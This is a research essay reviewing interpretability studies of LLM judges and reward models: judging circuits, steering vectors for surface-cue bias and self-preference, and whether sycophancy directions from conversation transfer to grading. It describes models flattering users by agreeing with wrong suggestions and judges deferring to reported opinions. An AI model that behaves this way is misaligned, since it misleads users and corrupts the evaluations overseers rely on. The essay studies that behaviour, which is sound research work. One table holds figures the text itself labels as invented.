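Experimenters who look only at acceptance rates could mistake a change in a grader's general tendency to say yes for a change in deference. Suppose a grader's log-odds of accepting a right answer are 2, and a note of approval adds 1. The grader accepts 88% of right answers without the note and 95% with it, so deference measured this way is 7 points. Subtracting a direction that lowers all the log-odds by 1 reduces these rates to 73% and 88%. Measured deference doubles to 15 points, although the note still adds 1 to the log-odds. Experimenters should therefore compare log-odds as well as percentages.

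The two explanations are easier to tell apart when the grader sees a correct answer with a note wrongly calling it incorrect. Subtracting a tendency to say yes would make the grader even less likely to accept the answer, while subtracting deference would make it more likely to accept it.

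## Which internal directions move a judge's verdict

Predicting how a sycophancy direction would affect an LLM judge requires some idea of what changes the judge's grades. Several groups have looked for internal directions that do this. Their experiments all test the evaluator role and take the directions from grading prompts rather than from conversations with users.

### From a text to a score

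A grading prompt often ends with a word such as "Rating:", and the model predicts the next token as it would in any other text. The activation at that last position gives each possible score a probability, and the judge usually prints the most likely one. The expected rating uses all of the probabilities:

expected rating = Σ r × P(r)

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 45% to a score of 3, 40% to a 4 and 15% to a 5. It prints 3, the most likely score, and its expected rating is 3.70. A small push that swaps the first two probabilities changes the printed score to 4 but raises the expected rating only to 3.75.

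Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced how the expected rating arises in five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models rated the grammar of a sentence, whether one statement follows from another, the similarity of two sentences, the helpfulness of a response and the positivity of a review. For each task, the researchers paired prompts of equal length that deserved opposite ratings. They then estimated the importance of each connection between a component S that writes information and a component R that reads it:

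importance ≈ (S on one prompt − S on the other) · ∇R

Here ∇R measures how much the expected rating would change if R's input changed slightly. A connection matters if it carries a different signal for good and bad examples and the rating is sensitive to that signal. To check the estimates, the researchers ran the model on one prompt of a pair and set the top-ranked connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. These circuits are very sparse, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections for the grammar task. The method recovered almost none of the difference for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and reviews.

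### Shared evaluation and separate formatting

Feldhus and colleagues repeated the tracing with prompts that asked for a label, such as yes or no, instead of a rating. They call the part shared by both circuits the "latent evaluator" and the parts that only one format uses "task formatters". In Gemma-3-12B, the two grammar circuits contained 17 attention heads in total. Three served both formats, nine only ratings and five only labels. Those three heads were also among the ten that both formats used for sentence similarity. Any two of this model's rating circuits for different tasks shared about half or more of their components.

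The shared components might be needed for any task. To test this, the researchers set their outputs to zero and asked the models factual questions. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of components of the same size. The table gives accuracy on four-option clinical knowledge questions and on true-or-false claims.

| Model | Shared components removed | Clinical: intact | Clinical: shared removed | Clinical: random removed | Claims: intact | Claims: shared removed | Claims: random removed |
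|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78% | 48% | 20% | 82% | 84% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76% | 47% | 22% | 79% | 48% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79% | 18% | 56% | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88% | 85% | 63% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79% | 82% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

In most cases, removing the shared components did less damage than removing random ones. Gemma-3-12B is the clear exception. Removing its three shared heads lowered its scores on three sets of knowledge questions by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads had no effect.

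The random-removal control is less informative than it looks. In the two smallest models, random removal reduced accuracy to roughly chance, so removing the shared components only had to do better than that. In Gemma-3-27B, neither removal had much effect. The random result for Qwen2.5-14B averages three trials with a standard deviation of 31 points.

The evidence that these components are necessary for judging comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the signals on the circuit's connections, one connection after another, with signals from the prompt that deserved the opposite rating. Accuracy held up to a point and then collapsed. On the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, replacing a single connection was often enough. Signals from an opposite example ought to change a verdict, so this shows that the connections carry the judgment,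 but not that zeroing the components would destroy judging while leaving knowledge intact. A direct test would zero the same components when testing judging and when testing knowledge, and would include random removals for the ratings too.

### Why steering crossed tasks but not formats

Feldhus and colleagues also built steering vectors at the shared components by subtracting activations for low ratings from activations for high ones. A vector from one task worked well on others. The table shows the average expected rating on a five-point scale before and after steering in two cases. In the first, a vector from grammar ratings is applied while the model rates whether one statement follows from another. In the second, a vector from yes-or-no answers about sentence similarity is applied while the model rates the same material from 1 to 5.

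| Model | Across tasks: before | Across tasks: after | Across formats: before | Across formats: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.75 | 4.94 | 2.86 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.32 | 4.98 | 3.04 | 3.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.27 | 4.21 | 3.40 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.87 | 4.96 | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.36 | 4.94 | 3.71 | 3.70 |

In Gemma-3-12B, the real vectors raised the average rating, while random vectors of the same length lowered it in all 20 runs. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't by itself explain the transfer across tasks.

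The vectors did not make the judges better at the task. Before steering, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.53 because half of the prompts deserved high ratings and half low ones. Steering made the model so lenient that it gave almost every pair of statements a 5, including pairs that contradicted each other, and the standard deviation fell to 0.05. When the researchers translated the activations of the shared components into vocabulary, the leading words included "confirm", "verify", "validate" and "perfectly". A direction that makes a judge affirm any input is an obvious candidate for overlap with an assistant's tendency to agree, although translating activations into words can't show that the model uses them that way.

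Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failure across formats to the task formatters, separate parts of the network that each turn the evaluator's single judgment into a word or a digit for one format. To test this, they copied all of the evaluator's activations from a prompt that earned a 5 into a prompt whose answer would have been "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks and in 66% on reviews. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 97% of cases on sentence similarity but in about 5% or fewer on every other task. The task with three competing labels was hard for every model except Qwen2.5-7B.

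A transfer could also fail because the evaluator's own activations depend on the format, as the researchers acknowledge. They reject this explanation partly because steering worked across tasks. But those tasks all used ratings, so that success is little evidence that the evaluator works the same way for yes-or-no answers. The evidence that a single evaluator handles every format is strong in Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker in the other models.

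Either explanation complicates tests of cross-role transfer. If a direction found in yes-or-no grading can fail to move a 1-to-5 rating of the same sentences, a direction found in conversation could fail for the same reason, even if the two roles represent agreement identically. A fairer test would have the grader answer in a format close to that of the conversation, and would also record the expected rating. When Feldhus and colleagues copied activations from a confident "yes" into rating prompts, the expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations of model and task. In 22 of the 24, however, the printed rating reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs.

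### How deep in the network a verdict forms

Whether an edit changes the verdict depends on the layer as well as the format. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 41 open judges as they compared two answers, copying in activations from a run with a different verdict. The earliest layer at which this reliably flipped the output was, at the median, 58% of the way through the network. With a logit lens, the final verdict became readable only at 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the edit flipped the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the lens made it readable.

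In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the depth is about layer 19. Wang and colleagues found that a user's opinion took over at around layers 16 to 19 when the same model was in conversation. The match is suggestive, but it applies to comparisons between two answers. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the decision formed at 90% to 100% of the depth, or layers 29 to 32. A sycophancy direction from the middle of the network might therefore act just before the verdict forms in a comparison, but many layers before it forms in rubric scoring.

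The same work gives an example of judges whose activations contain better information than their verdicts. On a benchmark where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time on average. Probes trained to predict the human labels from the judges' activations were right 84.6% of the time. Much of that gain came from surface features, since a rule that always picks the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, probes had no advantage.

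Mukherjee and Sitaram show that this information is decodable and that editing the activations changes the verdict, but not that the judges used the information to reach their verdicts. How early a judge's verdict could be changed was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on it. They found a correlation of only 0.31 between the importance that a common attribution method assigned to components and the effect of intervening on them. That is a reason for caution about circuits found by estimating importance, unless researchers also test them with interventions, as Feldhus and colleagues did for theirs.

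### Seven surface cues

To find out what affects a rating, Feldhus and colleagues changed the quality of the text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, instead kept the content of each answer fixed and changed how it was presented. They had six language models answer 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven cues. Four of the cues only add a short label or note, while the other three change the wording or insert citations. Seven judges, instructed to be strict and output only a number, scored all the versions from 1 to 10.

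The table gives the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers an average of 5.84.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | Few reviewers rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Diversity | From a member of a well-regarded group | −0.19 | From a member of a disliked group | −0.94 |
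| Authority | Invented citations | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Refinement | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output" | −0.57 |
| Prestige | Labelled as GPT-4's | +0.01 | Labelled as GPT-2's | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Neutral, scholarly words | +0.17 | Emotional tone | −0.07 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of all seven judges, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues changed scores much less. The strict instruction left plenty of room for scores to rise, so the difference can't be due to scores hitting the top of the scale.

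Xu and colleagues used human raters to test whether the cues contained information a careful reader would use. The raters gave answers with a bandwagon note an average of 2.97 on a scale where 3 meant the two versions were equally good. But they compared each answer with its original side by side, which makes it easy to see that only the note has changed, while the judges saw one version at a time.

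### Extracting and steering a bias direction

The researchers recorded the activation at the last token before the score, at every layer, with and without a cue. They subtracted the activation without the cue from the activation with it, and kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. They summarised these differences in several ways, including an outlier-resistant average and the direction of greatest variance. They also trained classifiers to separate biased examples from unbiased ones. At layer 25, directions from the same family of methods had cosine similarities of at least 0.91, but those from different families had similarities of only 0.55 to 0.65. The directions that best summarise a cue's effect and those that best detect it are therefore related but not the same, as Sadeghi and Becker found for other concepts.

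Detecting a cue is also easier than predicting whether it will change the score. One classifier, using activations from many layers, distinguished answers with unfavourable cues from the originals with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.84 at predicting which of the answers would lose a point or more. Judges' activations apparently reflect many cues that don't change their scores.

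Xu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, looking for the strongest push that still produced valid scores and kept the ranking of answers reasonably intact. Adding the direction for reported disapproval to answers with no note shifted scores by 3.43 points on average, about twice as far as the note did. It also disrupted the ranking, with a correlation of 0.58 between steered and original scores. When the note had lowered an answer's score, subtracting the direction removed 61% of the drop, or 51% on answers not used to compute the direction.

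Two controls test whether these effects are specific. One replaces the direction with random directions of the same length, and the other uses directions for three other cues. The table gives the average shift in scores.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
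| Refinement | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Random directions had a small effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the shifts. The other cues' directions, a harder test, produced 39% to 45% of the shift, which suggests that the cues have something in common but each also has its own effect.

The common part could just represent a low score. Xu and colleagues selected pairs in which the score had already fallen by two points, and the strongest bandwagon effect came from steering at the model's last layer, where very little computation remains before the model outputs the score digit. A direction taken from that layer almost certainly contains whatever makes a low digit more likely. The published figures average over the borrowed directions, so they don't show how well the bandwagon direction lowers scores when it replaces another cue's direction. If it worked better than that cue's own direction,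 it would probably be a purer "low score" direction rather than a representation of what reviewers think.

Results from earlier layers are more relevant to deference. A bandwagon direction at layer 15 shifted scores by 1.74 points with a push less than a tenth as strong. Later layers still process that change before the model produces a score. The tabulated controls cover only the strongest setting for each cue, so it isn't clear how much of the layer 15 effect is specific to the bandwagon cue.

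The results of subtraction are similarly ambiguous. Xu and colleagues tested it on answers whose scores had dropped, and a vector that raised every score would also move those scores back towards their original values. Testing it on poor answers that never had a note would show whether the judge had become fairer or only more lenient.

### Does the bandwagon effect fit sycophancy?

Of the seven cues, the bandwagon cue is the closest to deference, because it reports other people's opinion of the answer. Reported disapproval lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points. Reported approval also lowered it, by 0.46 points, whereas simple deference would have raised it. Approval lowered the average score on each of the nine benchmarks, including by 0.18 points on school mathematics and 0.78 on common-sense questions.

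The two results make more sense if the note has one effect by being there and another through the opinion it reports. Suppose that these effects add up, and that approval and disapproval are equally strong:

change with approval = n + o = −0.46

change with disapproval = n − o = −1.56

Solving these gives n = −1.01 and o = 0.55. On these assumptions, any note about reviewers lowers an answer's score by about a point. The reviewers' approval then raises the score by about half a point, and their disapproval lowers it by the same amount. The score therefore still falls when reviewers approve, which obscures the judge's tendency to follow them.

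The penalty may come from where the note appears. In the published example, the note states that either 96% or 19% "of previous reviewers rated this response as high-quality". It is inside the markers that enclose the answer, so the judge may read it as part of the answer. A strict judge could reasonably mark down an answer that ends by citing its own reviews. Brown and colleagues told their judges about an expert's review separately from the work, which tests deference more cleanly. They too found that negative opinions usually had more influence than positive ones.

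However, not every added note lowers the score. The same calculation for the refinement cue gives n = 0.10 and o = 0.67. Claiming that the answer had been carefully revised, without mentioning reviewers, moved the score at least as much as reporting a majority's opinion. This resembles the earlier finding that most conformity in language models does not require a speaker. The judge may be responding to favourable or unfavourable words about the answer, regardless of who said them.

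The grading prompt could have made the judge unusually dependent on such words. The paper defines the judge's input as containing both the question and the answer, but the published templates have a slot only for the answer. Without the question, a judge has little basis for deciding whether "the answer is (B)" is right.

Researchers could test this account directly with a neutral note, for example one mentioning that several reviewers had rated the response but omitting their ratings. Xu and colleagues steered only with the disapproval direction, which contrasts prompts with and without a note. Subtracting activations for disapproval from activations for approval would give a better direction, because it would remove whatever the two notes have in common. That direction would be more comparable to one from conversation, where researchers can contrast a user who thinks an answer is right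 with one who thinks it is wrong. The reviewers in the note are also not the judge's user, so even a direction that isolated their opinion perfectly would represent deference to a third party. Wang and colleagues' comparison of "I believe" with "they believe" suggests that such deference may differ from agreement with a user.

### A changed verdict is not a corrected verdict

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a steering vector can seem to remove a bias. It studies self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose the better summary each time. Three models from other families also voted, and the researchers treated the majority as the correct verdict. Llama's preference for its own summary counted as justified if the majority agreed and unjustified otherwise.

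The researchers built one steering vector from the difference between average activations in unbiased and biased choices, and another by optimising it to make the desired answers more likely. They made two versions of each, one using prompts that told Llama which summary was its own and one using prompts that hid this. They also tried a written reminder about self-preference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on preferred and rejected answers. The table shows the share of choices each intervention reversed.

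| Intervention | Authorship | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Justified choice of other summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | Shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Contrastive vector | Hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | Shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector | Hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | – | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Written reminder | – | 0% | 100% | 88% |

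An ideal intervention would reverse every choice in the first of the three result columns and none in the other two. The contrastive vector mostly made Llama prefer GPT-3.5's writing. It reversed nearly all of Llama's choices of its own summary, whether right or wrong, and left most of its choices of GPT-3.5's summary unchanged.

Whether this improves the judge depends on how often its self-preference was unjustified. Suppose Llama chooses its own summary 100 times and is wrong 40 times. When the judge is told who wrote each summary, the contrastive vector corrects about 39 of the wrong choices but spoils about 56 of the right ones, so the number of right choices falls from 60 to 43. A judge that always chose the other summary would be right 40 times. DPO corrects only about 20 wrong choices, roughly half as many as the vector, but it spoils only about 7 right ones, so the number of right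 choices rises to 73. DPO's figures may be too favorable, because the researchers trained it on examples of all three kinds, possibly including some of the test examples.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation. The choice of examples could also explain the result. If Llama mostly chose GPT-3.5's summary in the unbiased examples, the difference in averages would largely represent choosing that summary, just as a sycophancy vector can pick up answer letters when they are badly balanced. They also warn that Llama's preference for summaries in a particular position interfered with their results, even though they discarded cases where swapping the order changed the choice. This position preference might help explain the strange figures for the written reminder.

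The same problem arises with deference. Suppose an expert's note persuades a grader to accept 100 answers, and the expert is right about 70 of them. A vector that makes the grader reject all 100 would remove every sign of deference to the note, but it would also cut correct verdicts from 70 to 30. Anyone who subtracts a sycophancy direction from a grader therefore has to report what happens to verdicts that were already right, including those where the note and the answer were both correct.

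### The missing comparison with conversation

None of the results above compares a judging direction with a direction for agreeing with users. Xu and colleagues mention sycophancy only as one of the behaviours others have studied in generated text. Their bandwagon direction could be the same one that makes an assistant accept a user's mistake, or it could be unrelated.

Researchers could make a first comparison in an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and colleagues and Barzdukas and colleagues both extracted judging directions from it, and Vennemeyer and colleagues and Baez and colleagues extracted directions for sycophancy in conversation. Researchers could recompute these directions at the same layers and measure the cosines between them. They should not expect values near 1 even if the two roles share a representation, because directions from Xu and colleagues' two families of methods had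 a cosine of only about 0.6 for the same cue in the same role. Whatever the cosines are, researchers would still have to steer the judge with the conversation direction to test whether it changes the verdict.

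## Sycophancy directions applied to judges and reward models

Steering a judge with a direction taken from conversation is only part of a full cross-role test, which would use one open model in both roles and extract a direction from each. In conversation, researchers would take the model's activations when a user thinks an answer is right and subtract its activations when a user thinks the same answer is wrong. In grading, they would do the same with a reviewer's note that approves or disapproves of the answer. They would then steer both roles with each direction.

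| Direction | Steering in conversation | Steering in grading |
|---|---|---|
| From conversation | Checks that the direction works where it came from | Tests transfer to grading |
| From grading | Tests transfer to conversation | Checks that the direction works where it came from |
| Random, same length | Shows the effect of disturbance alone | Shows the effect of disturbance alone |

The grading runs need both right and wrong answers, each graded once with no note, once with a note of approval and once with a note of disapproval. Researchers can then measure leniency, deference and accuracy separately.

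Steering by a fixed amount could have a strong effect in one role and a weak effect in the other, because activations may vary more along the direction in conversations than in grading prompts. Yang and colleagues handled a similar problem across layers and models by measuring steering strength in units of σ, the standard deviation of their example activations along the direction. They also discarded any setting that cut the total probability of the two valid answers, A and B, by more than half. A grading experiment could apply the same rule to the total probability of the valid scores.

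However, that rule can exclude useful layers. Yang and colleagues used it to choose layer 13 in OLMo 3, where adding the direction raised the sycophancy of written replies only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100. Steering at layer 15, which the rule had excluded, raised sycophancy more. A cross-role test at a single layer could therefore miss real transfer between the roles.

Testing transfer in only one direction could also mislead. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would verify its own answers. A probe trained on an entailment task (whether one statement follows from another) scored 0.934 on trivia questions, where a probe trained on trivia scored 0.986 and guessing scores 0.5. On the entailment task, the trivia probe scored only 0.587, while the probe trained on that task scored 0.868. The two probes had a cosine similarity of just 0.13,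 so a low cosine didn't prevent good transfer in one direction.

Baez and colleagues tested transfer both ways between factual and opinion sycophancy, but only in the assistant role. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers assistants with a vector for a "Judge" character. The vector comes from role-played responses, not from grading.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They show what might happen if researchers added a conversation direction to a judge.

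| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, no note | 90% | 97% |
| Wrong answers accepted, no note | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted, note of approval | 60% | 72% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| Criterion, c | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Deference on wrong answers | 20 points | 2 points |

Sensitivity is the measure d′ used earlier to compare judges. The criterion shows how much evidence a judge needs before it accepts an answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to when language models act, gives the standard formula:

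c = −½ [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting answers. Before steering, the two z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c is −½(1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51. After steering, they are 1.88 and 0.52, so d′ is 1.36 and c is −1.20. Steering mostly made the judge more lenient, and slightly reduced its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

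The small loss in d′ might be noise. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers in each run, and treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the change in d′ would be about 0.25, which is larger than the change. The standard error for the criterion would be half that, so the shift of 0.69 would be clear. The experiment would still need random directions as a control. If they also raised acceptance of wrong answers to 65%, most of the added leniency would come from disturbing the model.

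Overall accuracy could hide the change or make it look like an improvement. If half the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 63.5%. If nine in ten are right, it rises from 87% to 90.3%, because the additional right answers the judge accepts outnumber the additional wrong ones.

Adding the sycophancy direction makes the judge accept far more wrong answers, but it also lowers the judge's measured deference. A note of approval raises acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points before steering and by only 2 afterwards. An experimenter who measured only deference might wrongly conclude that steering had made the judge more independent.

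Part of the fall is a ceiling effect, since acceptance that starts at 70% has less room to rise. If the note still added as much to the log-odds as before (0.81), acceptance would rise 14 points, from 70% to 84%, so the ceiling explains 6 of the 18 points lost. The other 12 may have been lost because steering made the judge ignore notes, or because steering had already produced the effect that the note normally has. The second explanation would be evidence *for* a shared mechanism.

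Testing the judge with a note of disapproval would help separate these explanations. A judge that ignores notes would still accept about 70% of the wrong answers. If approval had no effect only because steering had already raised the acceptance rate, disapproval could still lower it. Weaker steering would also help, because it would leave more room for approval to raise the rate.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found ceilings like this when models judged whether an AI had written a text, after being told that AI texts made up either 20% or 80% of the collection. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the models gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share they were told. In the 14 comparisons where the models avoided such extremes, the criterion moved reliably every time, while sensitivity did so only three times.

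### Trait vectors applied to a grader

A limited search of papers from 2026 found no experiment that extracts a sycophancy direction from each role and applies each direction in both roles. *Persona Matters* comes closest. Wu and Henriksson extracted vectors for seven character traits from assistant-style replies, including one that runs from candid to sycophantic. They used the vectors to steer three models, first as the models answered exam questions and then as they graded answers.

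To build the vectors, the researchers gave each model 20 questions under instructions that asked for a trait or its opposite. The sycophantic instruction told the model to agree with people's opinions and say what they wanted to hear, even if that made its answers less accurate. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. They then took the difference in average activations between the two sets, and added or subtracted twice that vector at a layer near the middle of the model.

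The exam has ten questions in science and English for pupils in grades 8 to 10. Each model wrote 1,500 answers, some unsteered and the rest steered towards or away from each trait. Each model then graded all 4,500 answers under 15 settings, one unsteered and 14 steered. The table gives average grades on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average when unsteered | Most lenient steering | Harshest steering |
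|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | +0.029, away from evil | −0.028, towards impolite |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | +0.023, towards optimistic | −0.030, towards humorous |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | +0.233, away from evil | −0.101, away from hallucinating |

Wu and Henriksson report that graders steered towards "good" or optimistic traits tend to be lenient, and those steered towards evil or impolite ones tend to be harsh. They plot the shift for each trait but give no separate number for the sycophantic grader, so its shift is known only to lie within the extremes in the table. In the Qwen models, sycophancy changed the average grade by no more than 0.030 in either direction, which is less than a tenth of a mark on a question marked out of 3. In gpt-oss-20b, the shift could be anywhere from −0.101 to +0.233, and the upper end would be 0.7 marks on the same question. Readers therefore can't tell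 from the published numbers whether the sycophantic grader in gpt-oss-20b was lenient.

Steering had small average effects on the Qwen models' grades, but its effects on particular questions could be large. For an essay about censorship, the gap between Qwen3-4B's most lenient and harshest settings was 0.338, compared with 0.021 for a question about cell membranes. The overall gap of 0.057 is an average over ten questions, so the censorship essay contributes at most 0.034 to it. A sycophancy vector might therefore matter for grading essays even in a model where it hardly changes the average. Across the models, grades in English were 2.5 to 3 times as sensitive to steering as grades in science, probably because science rubrics leave less room for interpretation.

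The experiment tested leniency but not deference, because the graders saw no stated opinion of any answer. It also can't show whether the lenient graders gave extra marks to answers that deserved them. The exam comes with human grades for real pupils' answers, but the models graded answers that other models had written. Without correct grades for those answers, there is no way to calculate d′ or to tell a fairer grader from one that gives everyone more marks. Wu and Henriksson found no sign that the steered graders favoured a particular kind of pupil, since the graders shifted their marks by similar amounts whatever trait had shaped an answer.

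The answering half of the experiment doesn't measure sycophancy either. GPT-5.2 graded the quality of the steered answers, and no user stated an opinion for the model to agree with. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the sycophancy vector makes these models more sycophantic when they answer users, the role the vector came from. If the vector doesn't, a weak effect on grading would be unsurprising and would reveal little about whether the two roles share a representation.

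The vectors may also disrupt the model generally instead of changing only the intended trait. In Qwen3-4B, steering towards any of the seven opposites, including "candid" and "factual", lowered answer quality, and many traits lowered it whichever way the researchers steered. Wu and Henriksson conclude that the vectors often act as disturbances instead of controlled changes of style. They report no tests with random vectors, which Feldhus and colleagues used to check their judging vectors. In grading, steering towards "evil" and "good" had opposite effects, which a general disruption should not produce. This is some evidence against pure disturbance, but it concerns a trait other than sycophancy.

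The researchers also attribute the larger shifts in gpt-oss-20b to its architecture, a mixture of experts that uses only part of the network for each token. The steering method could also explain the shifts. The researchers multiplied every vector by 2 without adjusting for its length or for the size of the model's activations, so the same setting could be a much stronger push in one model than in another. Measuring the push in standard deviations, as Yang and colleagues did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

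### Penalising agreement in a reward model

Reward models allow a different kind of intervention, because researchers can correct the number that a reward model gives without changing how it writes. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic replies from others. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the reward R:

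R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that, among replies about the same poem, the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward. A chat model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model picked the best. Users either said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no view. Under the original reward, the chosen comment followed the user's opinion more closely as the pool of comments grew, while with the penalty it became less sycophantic.

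This is evidence that a signal from an evaluator's activations can reduce sycophancy in what an assistant sends to its users. It doesn't show that the two models share a sycophancy direction, because the chat model's activations didn't change. The penalty only changed which of the chat model's comments the reward model selected, and a human editor who threw out flattering comments would have the same effect.

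Fein and colleagues tried removing agreement from the reward model's activations instead. They used prompts in which a user asks a question and adds "I think the answer is", followed by a suggestion. The assistant gives the suggested answer in one set of replies and a different answer in the other. They averaged each set's activations at the last layer, just before the step that produces the reward. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length one, is a direction p for agreement.

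Although the two methods look different, they are closely related. If the reward is a weighted sum of the last activation, R = u·h + b, then removing p gives

R after removal = R − (u·p)(p·h)

Removing p is equivalent to penalising agreement with S = p·h and λ = u·p, so it subtracts exactly the reward given along p. A larger λ would make the reward model favour disagreement. On the examples used to build p, removal also makes the average reward the same for agreeing and disagreeing, though individual pairs can still differ.

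The five reward models are the ones that favoured users' wrong suggestions in 24% to 63% of cases. The next table gives unweighted averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions. The columns for wrong suggestions cover questions whose answers the model had ranked correctly without a suggestion, and the columns for right suggestions cover questions whose answers it had ranked incorrectly without one.

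| Reward model | Followed wrong suggestion: before | Followed wrong suggestion: after | Followed right suggestion: before | Followed right suggestion: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

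On average, removing the direction cut agreement with wrong suggestions by about 6 percentage points and agreement with right ones by about 24. The results varied widely between question sets. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On school mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of following wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its rate of following right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

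Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as signals the reward model needs, so simple linear removal of agreement also removes those signals. They support this with a second test, which used classifiers to distinguish agreement with wrong users from agreement with right users based on the last layer's activations. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers for answer length, which was much easier to remove, scored up to 1.00.

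The loss of agreement with right suggestions is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. The reward model gets these questions wrong by itself, so if it were completely unaffected by users' suggestions, it would agree with none of the right ones. Successfully removing the user's influence should therefore cause a large fall in agreement. On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen-8B ended up following right and wrong suggestions almost equally often (16.8% and 16.0%), which fits a general loss of user influence. Whether this loss is desirable depends on whether a reward model should treat a user's opinion as evidence when it can't determine the answer itself.

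AllenAI-Llama-8B's results in mathematics are better evidence of entanglement. After the removal, the model followed more wrong suggestions and fewer right ones. Damage to its ability to recognise correct answers could explain both changes, but a loss of influence can't explain the increase.

The damage might come from the examples used to build p. If most of the suggested answers in them were wrong, the agreeing replies would mostly be wrong too, and p would include part of the difference between wrong and right answers. If most suggestions were right, p would include the same difference with the opposite sign. Removing p has the same effect whatever its sign, so either imbalance would erase some of the reward model's information about which answers are correct. Using right suggestions in half of the examples would cancel this out, much as Yang and colleagues balanced the letters A and B.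 If agreement with wrong suggestions still rose after that, the entanglement would be in the model rather than in the examples.

The choice of layer could also matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in assistants were least alike in the later-middle layers and became somewhat more similar again near the end. If the same is true of reward models, the last layer is a poor place to remove one kind of agreement without the other. Fein and colleagues' result would then apply to that layer and not to the whole network.

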